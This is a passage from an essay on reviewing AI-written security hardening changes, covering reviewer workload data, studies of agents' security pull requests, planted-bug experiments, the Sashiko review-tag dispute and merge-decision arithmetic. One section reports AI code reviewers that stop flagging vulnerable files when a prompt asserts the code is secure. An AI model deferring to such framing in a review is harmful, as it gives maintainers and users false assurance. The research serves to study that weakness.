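The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to say, but most of the additional reviews left no evidence of careful reading.

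Reviewers at this company did examine AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Authors were no more likely to skip human review for them. By the end of the study, around 90% of pull requests carried the label, so the decline in commented reviews affected nearly all pull requests.

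The company's output doubled, but the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one did not rise. Each developer made about 1.8 times as many pull requests and about 1.4 times as many reverts. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Reverts are even less informative about hardening, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing a change. Developers removed the bcachefs annotation after it produced false alarms. If its count had been too high instead of too low, there would have been no alarms and probably no revert. A company could therefore merge many ineffective protections while its revert rate stayed flat or fell. The study covered ordinary product development and did not separate out security changes, so it can't show whether this happened.

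Other evidence suggests that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others, though part of that decline may reflect longer changes. Most pull requests still received a formal human review. The share stayed near 80% for non-AI pull requests and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI ones.

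The trend is mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14%, the same as for pull requests by people. They contrast this with a study by a different Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

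In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Reviewers also need someone to answer their questions. In the block-layer and KUnit threads, they asked what the tests could show, and Wendling was there to give useful answers. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a newcomer who sent many machine-generated documentation patches and never responded to the reviewers' sharp questions. He argues that someone who had written those pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them. If nobody answers a question about where the program allocates a buffer, the reviewer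 of a bounds annotation has to find out alone or trust that the annotation is correct.

### How security changes by AI agents fare

Two studies published in 2026 examined security pull requests from AIDev, a collection of work by AI coding agents. Both used the same 33,596 pull requests from fairly popular GitHub projects. Nearly all were opened in 2025, so the findings may not reflect how reviewers treat agents' work in 2026.

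For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), two researchers read 2,598 candidate pull requests from AI agents and identified 1,293 as real security changes, including vulnerability fixes, new protections and policy edits. Of those that had closed, 61.5% had been merged, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of human-written security pull requests in the same projects. The agents' security changes stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours and received an average of 2.5 comments, while their other pull requests stayed open for a median of about seven minutes and received an average of 1.0.

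On the whole, then, reviewers gave these changes more scrutiny than the agents' other work, which counts against the idea that a security label lulls them. But the extra caution almost disappeared for pull requests with short descriptions:

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
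| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Pull requests in the first two rows typically closed within minutes, whether or not they concerned security. Time open also varied by type of change, with a median of 10 hours for new security features, 3.4 hours for vulnerability fixes, and less than one hour for configuration and policy changes. Many hardening changes are short configuration or policy changes.

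These times measure only how long a pull request stayed open, and a few minutes may be enough to review a one-line setting. Description length is only a rough guide to the size of a change. OpenAI's Codex wrote the shortest descriptions and had 86.6% of its security changes merged, so the table partly reflects differences between agents.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used a narrower filter, which left 675 pull requests. They ran the free scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each change and found that 104 of the changes (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding. Adding up their figures for each agent gives 51 of the 354 merged changes (14.4%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Reviewers' decisions had almost no relation to whether Semgrep flagged a change.

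The merged pull requests were not noticeably cleaner than the rejected ones, which suggests that reviewers weren't looking systematically for new weaknesses. This doesn't prove that they missed real vulnerabilities, because many scanner findings are harmless. Over a third of the findings were inefficient text patterns, most of them in rejected pull requests from a single agent. Maintainers also often rejected changes for reasons unrelated to security, such as inactivity or missing tests.

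The same study offers little support for the idea that fluent explanations win approval. Of the commit messages that explained both what had changed and why, 45.6% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of weaker messages. Differences between agents explain some of this gap, since Codex wrote mostly weak messages and had nearly all of its work accepted. Good explanations may still mislead the people who read them.

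Many of these changes may have had no second reader. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review, 22.6% had reviews only from AI agents, and about 16% showed any human participation. A developer who reads an agent's work and merges it without comment leaves no record of having read it, so the share of pull requests that nobody read is lower than 61.4%.

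### Experiments with human reviewers

Tool logs can't show what a reviewer missed, so experiments with planted problems give more direct evidence. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small Java and Python programs and had 29 professional developers review them. They asked each developer to review three different programs, one unaided, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers presented this last review as automatically generated. Of the 29 developers, 18 completed all three reviews.

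| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No automated review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| Review by GPT-4 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Review listing every problem | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who received them added few others. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Developers reviewing alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. The extra issues in the GPT-4-assisted reviews were mostly minor, so those reviews were longer but did not identify more of the severe problems.

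The developers' confidence was about the same whichever way they started. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that an automated review saves time. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before looking at the automated comments.

The experiment included only 24 reviews for each starting point, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The narrowing of attention still seems likely to carry over to reviews of hardening changes. If an automated review doesn't mention that a protection is missing, a reviewer who starts from it is less likely to check for that protection. The reviews that started from a complete list also show that relying on an automated review does no harm when it is correct.

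A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code may behave differently. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people reviewing Python code with planted faults. Some participants saw certain passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages unlabelled. The label did not make people look less carefully, and they spent longer on the code. This is a counterexample to the idea that reviewers simply become complacent about AI-written code, although volunteers in a laboratory don't have a queue of other changes to review.

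Older experiments studied people writing code with an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect among 58 students writing C code with pointers and arrays. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the unassisted group. The models in both experiments are obsolete, but the mismatch between confidence and security in the first still matters because someone who is confident in a change is unlikely to test it.

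### AI reviewers and the power of a description

The description that comes with a change can also sway a model brought in to review it when people can't keep up. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable source files and 250 repaired ones from real projects. Each model judged each file under five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it had none.

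The table shows how often the models reported a vulnerability when the prompt was neutral and when it firmly described the code as free of the flaw. The figures for repaired files are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "secure" | Repaired files flagged, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
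| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's drop from 97.2% to 3.6% makes its loss of ability look larger than it was, because the model could barely tell vulnerable files from repaired ones with either prompt. Given the neutral prompt, it flagged almost every file, including the repaired ones. When the prompt described the code as secure, it flagged almost none.

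When the prompt called the files secure, Claude Opus 4.5 missed somewhat more vulnerable files but raised far fewer alarms about repaired ones. The gap between how often it flagged vulnerable files and how often it flagged repaired files grew from about 8 percentage points to about 18, so the description arguably helped it tell them apart. But some of its correct answers were lucky, since 46.0% of its reasons for flagging a vulnerable file under the neutral prompt pointed to something other than the actual vulnerability.

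For hardening, the practical concern is the fall in alarms on vulnerable files, because these changes nearly always come with a claim that they make the code safer. Milder wording had little effect on the newer models, and Opus 4.5 still flagged 93.7% of vulnerable files when the prompt only suggested that the code was secure. In a separate test with deliberately misleading descriptions, hiding the description from the AI reviewer restored detection in every affected case. The main experiment used whole files, with a median length of 707 lines, rather than diffs. Some of the repaired files may also have contained other real flaws, so some of the alarms about them may have been correct.

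### The dispute over Sashiko's approvals

The use of AI reviewers in Linux led to an argument about what their approval means. Sashiko is an open-source tool that uses a language model to review kernel patches and emails the results to developers. In May 2026, its public service used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had started to reply with a `Reviewed-by` tag, the line kernel developers use to vouch for a patch, when it found no problems.

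On May 16, the kernel maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, demanded an end to review tags from tools. The kernel's rules define the tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion, and Kozlowski argued that a tool can't have an opinion or take responsibility for one. Kozlowski also considered the reviews poor, estimating that roughly 80–90% of the problems they reported were false.

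Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that no rule explicitly barred AI agents from using the tag. Roeck had the opposite experience, finding roughly 80–90% of the reports correct. Sashiko had found real bugs in patches that already had tags, presumably from human reviewers, and after several weeks Roeck trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". Roeck added that a human review doesn't guarantee a bug-free patch either.

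Neither figure came from a published count, and both may be honest impressions of different parts of the kernel. An earlier analysis by Brian Exelbierd, summarised in LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026), suggests one way this could happen. Most of Sashiko's reviews reported no problems outside the patch, but those that did often reported several. A maintainer of old code with many known faults could therefore get far more irrelevant reports than a maintainer of other code. The analysis counted only problems that Sashiko marked as older than the patch, and a reader pointed out that this misses some.

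Several developers objected to the tag for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Konstantin Ryabitsev noted that it binds a person to the change, and that many tools copy later messages about the code to the address in the tag. Laurent Pinchart tolerated weak reviews from newcomers because newcomers improve with practice, but he didn't expect a bot to learn from replies. Corbet, who wrote the rule with human reviewers in mind, suggested a separate tag such as "Scanned-by".

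Roman Gushchin, who works on Sashiko, said the tag was meant to show maintainers that the tool had finished and found nothing, so they wouldn't have to check its website. Gushchin paused the tags the same day and accepted a suggestion to report clean results in an ordinary sentence instead.

Jani Nikula, a graphics developer at Intel, thought that Sashiko often asked good questions. But he noted that while a maintainer can check a reported problem against the code, a bare approval doesn't show how thorough the review was. The quality of a review also depends on the model and computing budget behind the service, and both can change while the name stays the same. Kozlowski pointed to a one-line patch that Sashiko had approved but the maintainer still found inadequate. Bounds annotations are usually one-line patches.

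The developers of the ext4 file system took a more favourable view. Theodore Ts'o reported that they had tried sending Sashiko's reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, found the rate of false reports low enough, and decided to copy the reviews to their whole mailing list. Mauro Carvalho Chehab disliked the long emails but would still value a tool with 20–30% of a reviewer's accuracy if it were good at finding security problems. Developers can use Sashiko's findings this way without treating a lack of findings as approval.

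### What AI reviewers catch

Roeck's good experience fits recent measurements. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in open-source projects and traced each one to the change that introduced it. They then asked AI agents to review 1,000 of those changes without telling them about the bugs. An agent succeeded if a panel of three models, which agreed closely with human graders, judged that one of its five most serious comments identified the bug.

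The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more useful here because it shows that a machine can often find bugs that the original reviewers missed.

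In the model above, a second review by a machine that caught 64% of the defects a tired human reviewer had missed would cut the 12 bad merges to about four. This assumes that the machine is as good at finding missing protections as ordinary bugs, and that people don't review less carefully because they know a second review is coming.

There are reasons to expect a lower rate for hardening. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody noticed, and a protection that has no effect may never be reported as a bug. Agents did worse on bugs they could find only by reading code elsewhere in the project, and whether a bounds annotation is correct often depends on a distant allocation. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where more of the bugs were of that kind. Agents failed in some cases because they relied on a misleading description or code comment, so the problem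 that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured persists with newer models. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, which Kozlowski and Roeck disagreed about.

The agents also spent most of their time reading and searching. The one based on Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps, and the one based on GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. A reviewer can find a wrong field or a misplaced check by reading, but is much less likely to notice that the compiler ignored an annotation or that a sandbox profile never took effect, because the source code looks correct in both cases.

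## Deciding whether to merge, and what may be claimed afterwards

Reading a hardening change is often not enough, so it is better to ask for evidence from running code before weighing the risks.

### State the protection

Nobody can test a description such as "hardens the upload handler", because no result would contradict it. A useful description names an action that was possible before the change and should now fail, and the legitimate use that should still work. For the upload handler, it might be "A request cannot delete a file outside the uploads folder, and users can still delete their own uploads."

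*EviRepair* (2026) describes a system of repair agents that works from a statement of this kind. Before writing a patch, the agents list the harmful inputs it must block, including variants, and the legitimate inputs it must still handle. The system accepts only patches that do both. It also defines a successful attack on the old program separately from safe behaviour in the new one. Having separate definitions would catch an upload handler that returns an error after deleting the file.

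If neither the author nor the agent can write such a sentence, there is no protection for the reviewer to approve. The edit may still be worth merging as ordinary cleanup.

### Ask for a test that fails without the change

The negative test should run twice, once on the old code and once on the new. In a Python project where the change is the latest commit, this takes four commands:

```sh
git worktree add ../before HEAD~1
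cp tests/test_uploads.py ../before/tests/
(cd ../before && pytest tests/test_uploads.py)   # should fail
pytest tests/test_uploads.py                     # should pass
```

The first run, on the old code, has to fail because the protection is missing. A failure caused by something else, such as a missing import, is not evidence that the protection works.

The lack of an existing test is not a good reason to skip this step. The developer of *cve bench*, a set of 20 vulnerability-repair tasks, planned to use the maintainers' security tests but found that many fixes came with none. So Claude Sonnet wrote the tests instead, using the advisory, the original code and the fix, and the developer kept only those that failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. This procedure catches a vacuous test, such as the one submitted to Linux for the stack-trace annotation, but not a narrow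 test that repeats a misunderstanding in the fix.

One negative test is a minimum. In *P2Patch* (2026), an experiment with automated repair, 41% of runs produced a patch that blocked the attack used to build it but failed against another attack on the same vulnerability. If the agent has seen the first test, a reviewer should try a second attack that the agent hasn't seen.

### Check the build that ships

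The same test should then run against whatever users receive, such as the container image, the installed package or the kernel with its release settings. If that is impractical, the reviewer can at least look for signs that the mechanism is on. For a seccomp filter, this command shows the mode of every thread in a running process, with the process number in place of `PID`:

```sh
grep Seccomp: /proc/PID/task/*/status
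```

If a C program on Linux uses fortified copies, the compiled file will usually refer to functions such as `__memcpy_chk`. Neither sign shows that the filter or the buffer size is right, so the negative test is still needed.

### What to ask about each kind of change

| Kind of change | Question to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Access policy | Which requests does the new policy allow that the old one refused? | A wildcard, or a missing condition such as ownership or a time limit |
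| Sandbox policy | Which part of the program needs each permission? | A list copied from a trace, or "allow" as the default |
| Bounds annotation | Which line allocates the buffer, and does the field hold that number before the first use? | A field that counts used space, or a new "unsafe" conversion |
| Configuration fix | Is the changed setting the one that the finding concerns? | A dangerous value that has moved to another line or file |
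| Added check | Does it run before the dangerous operation, and what happens when it fails? | A condition copied from the bug report, or an empty error handler |
| Suppressed warning | Why is the rule wrong here? | A suppression marker with no reason |
| Edited test | Why does the old test fail on the new code? | An assertion that now accepts both outcomes |

Some changes need less scrutiny than others. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) found that models were most reliable at repairs with one standard answer, such as replacing a hand-built database query with a parameterized one or a weak password hash with a strong one. Success rates for these repairs were often at or near 100%, but they may be too high because the scoring only checked that an insecure text pattern had disappeared and a secure one had appeared. In CyberScoop's *More than half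 of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett, a vice president at the security company Veracode, similarly says that automation can easily patch database injection, while cross-site scripting (getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) often needs more context because attackers can exploit it in several ways.

### Does an unreviewed patch do more harm than good?

1Password's researchers have a general answer to the merge question. They wrote that a patch that a model produced and no person reviewed has an expected value that is "net-negative by a considerable margin", as TechRadar quotes them. Let G be the value of a good fix and D the cost of a defective one. If a share *c* of patches is clean and a share *d* is defective, merging them unread pays off on average when

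c × G > d × D, or D/G < c/d

In the study of six complex vulnerabilities, *c* was 26% and *d* was 53.9%, so patches break even when the harm from a defect is about 0.48 times the benefit of a good fix. This calculation assigns zero value to the 20.1% of patches that fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour.

The break-even point depends heavily on the data used. For example, 1Password's own count of robust fixes lowers it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes a Georgia Tech group's test of ten agent setups on 63 crashes from a US government competition in automated repair, in which the best agents correctly fixed about 71%.

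| What counts as good | Good | Defective | Break-even D/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, robust fixes only | 17% | 53.9% | 0.32 |
| 1Password, all clean fixes | 26% | 53.9% | 0.48 |
| 1Password, including fixes that changed behaviour | 46.1% | 53.9% | 0.86 |
| PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 40.8% | 1.45 |
| Team Atlanta, best agents | about 71% | about 29% | about 2.4 |

A bigger weakness is that one number, D, covers very different mistakes. Most of the defective patches, 49.3% of the total, left the vulnerability open and added nothing new. If nobody relies on such a patch, the program is about as exposed as it was before. Only 4.5% of all patches added a vulnerability, and about half of those had still fixed the old one. With F for the cost of false assurance and V for the cost of a new vulnerability, the average value of a patch is

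0.283 G − 0.515 F − 0.045 V

Suppose that a new vulnerability does as much harm as a good fix does good, so G and V are both 1. The average patch then has a net value of +0.24 if F is 0 and −0.28 if F is 1. The net value reaches zero when F is about 0.46, or about 0.39 if new vulnerabilities are as common as the 8% that the missed Linux errors imply. The model graders were also often wrong, so none of these figures is precise.

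The study's shares therefore don't settle whether unreviewed patches are harmful. Much depends on what people do once they believe the hole is closed. *ExploreRepair* (2026), a paper on another repair system, also warns that an incorrect patch may give developers unwarranted confidence. F is high if a team closes the ticket and lifts a temporary network block, and close to zero if it keeps the block until a negative test passes.

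Testing also raises the break-even ratio, even without human review. In the PatchBench results from Shen and colleagues, discarding every patch that failed against the original exploit would raise the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol only from 1.45 to about 1.6. Also discarding those that failed against related attacks would raise it to about 2.6.

Human review removes more defects, but it takes time. The 1Password paper, as Wheeler quotes it, argues that judging a patch fully often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. With 26% of patches clean, a reviewer would read nearly four for each one worth keeping. The argument is strong for a complicated bug, although most of the understanding carries over from the first patch to the fourth. It is weaker for a bounds annotation, where the reviewer may only need to find the allocation and the lines that set the count. Generating and automatically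 validating the patches adds little to the cost in either case. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including validation.

### Why annotations and policies come out differently

If every change is either good or defective, merging without review pays off on average as long as the share of defects stays below

1 / (1 + D/G)

The costs in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on what the change replaces.

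| Change | Likely defect | Assumed D/G | Highest tolerable share of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds annotation on unchecked code | No effect | 0.1 | 91% |
| Bounds annotation in a service that must stay up | Crash in normal use | 2 | 33% |
| Access policy where there was none | Still too broad | 0.2 | 83% |
| Access policy replacing a stricter one | New access for attackers | 10 | 9% |

A wrong annotation usually does nothing or stops the program. Crashes can be disruptive, as when a kernel could not mount its file system, but people notice them and can undo the change. The main exception is a count that is too high, which can replace a correct size in the function that allocates the buffer.

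A new access policy can be worse than the old one without visible symptoms, and reverting it won't recover data that has already been copied. The 9% limit is also far below the failure rate in Zhou and colleagues' deliberately tricky scenarios.

There is a simple safeguard for a policy change that is supposed only to tighten access. Everything that the new policy permits should already have been permitted by the old one, apart from any exceptions that somebody has approved:

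P_new ⊆ P_old

For Cedar, a solver can check, for all possible requests, whether the new policy allows any that the old one refused. For other languages, a reviewer can replay logged refusals against the new policy and ask for an explanation of each one it now allows. An application can also query both policies for a while and grant a request only if both allow it. A mistake in the new policy then can't give anyone more access than before, though it can still block legitimate work.

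### The cost of not merging

Rejecting a change also carries risk, because the old weakness stays. If attackers have a 1% chance of using it in any given week, the chance that they use it during a ten-week wait for review is almost 10%. In its response to 1Password, Anthropic said that patch generation has outpaced verification, and recommended testing patches by running them, with experts as the final reviewers. A project that insists on a perfect version of every change will add to the backlog.

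When a reviewer turns down a fix, a person's replacement may not be better. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of open-source vulnerabilities that needed several patches, describes CVE-2018-7191 in Linux. The first patch added a check on a device's name, and a later patch had to correct that check and fix a vulnerability the first patch had introduced. flyingpenguin describes how the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and their version let a client crash the server.

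An imperfect protection can also be better than none, as with Docker's broad default seccomp profile. A patch that stops only the published exploit may hold off attackers who only copy that exploit. This protection may not last, because an automated system produced the bypasses in *P2Patch*, and attackers could build a similar one.

These arguments are strongest for a change that adds to existing defences and is easy to undo. They give little support to replacing a working defence with an untested one.

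### Merge, stage or reject

A change is ready to merge if its negative test fails on the old code and passes on the shipped build, and if any remaining mistake would probably be visible or harmless.

Staging suits a change that might be too strict or whose effects are hard to predict. For example, AppArmor's complain mode and a similar setting in the kernel's array-bounds sanitizer report violations without blocking them. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for switching to enforcement by a set date, or the project will keep a protection that blocks nothing.

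Reviewers should reject a change if its negative test also passes on the old code, if it removes a protection without explanation, or if a policy grants new access that nobody requested. They should say which of these was the reason, because an agent can often produce a narrower version quickly.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-generated patches have had net-negative value for open-source maintainers once triage and review are counted. Google's patch service for OSS-Fuzz therefore sends no patches to projects that restrict AI code, and any project can opt out. It covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, where the original crash provides a test. The service tests every fix in an isolated environment, and during the beta phase Google engineers also review every proposed patch.

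The engineers' review is temporary, and the announcement gives no criterion for ending it. The tests listed in the announcement don't include related attacks, although CodeMender can fuzz its patches. A project that wanted similar conditions for preventive hardening would need a negative test for each change.

### What to record

After the merge, other people will rely on a commit message, a security checklist or a line in an audit. What its author can honestly write depends on the evidence:

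| Evidence | What the author may write |
|---|---|
| The annotation or policy is in the source | "Annotated" or "policy present" |
| The mechanism is on in the released program | "Active in release 4.2" |
| The negative test fails on the old code and passes on the release | "Release 4.2 blocks this action by this route" |
| A solver finds no request outside the approved limits, and the application enforces the policy | "Release 4.2 allows nothing beyond these limits" |

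"Protected" is a stronger claim than "annotated" or "policy present", and it means little without the action and the release. An entry for the upload handler could be five lines long:

```text
Protection:  requests cannot delete files outside uploads/
Evidence:    test_uploads fails on the old code, passes on the 4.2 image
Not tested:  symbolic links, Windows build
Keep:        read-only mount of system folders
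Run again:   after any change of base image or Python version
```

A case from before language models shows why the release matters. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a security mailing list, May (2026) cited Debian's 2006 change to the cryptographic library OpenSSL as a warning about simple patches that look good. A Debian developer had removed a couple of lines that caused warnings from a memory-checking tool. Those lines fed unpredictable data into the random number generator, and without them the process number was almost the only thing that varied. Programs kept producing keys that looked normal, but on any one type of machine the generator had only 32,768 possible starting points. The fault came to light in May 2008. Updating the library didn't repair existing keys, so administrators had to find and replace every key made with an affected version.

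The "Keep" line matters because a harmless mistake can become dangerous when somebody removes another safeguard. In libwebp's Huffman code, for example, a developer who saw "annotated" in a checklist might delete the older manual comparison as redundant, and then nothing would stop an oversized table from overflowing its segment. Anyone removing an older safeguard should do so in a separate change, after running the negative test with that safeguard switched off. If it is left on, the test may pass only because the old safeguard blocks the attack.
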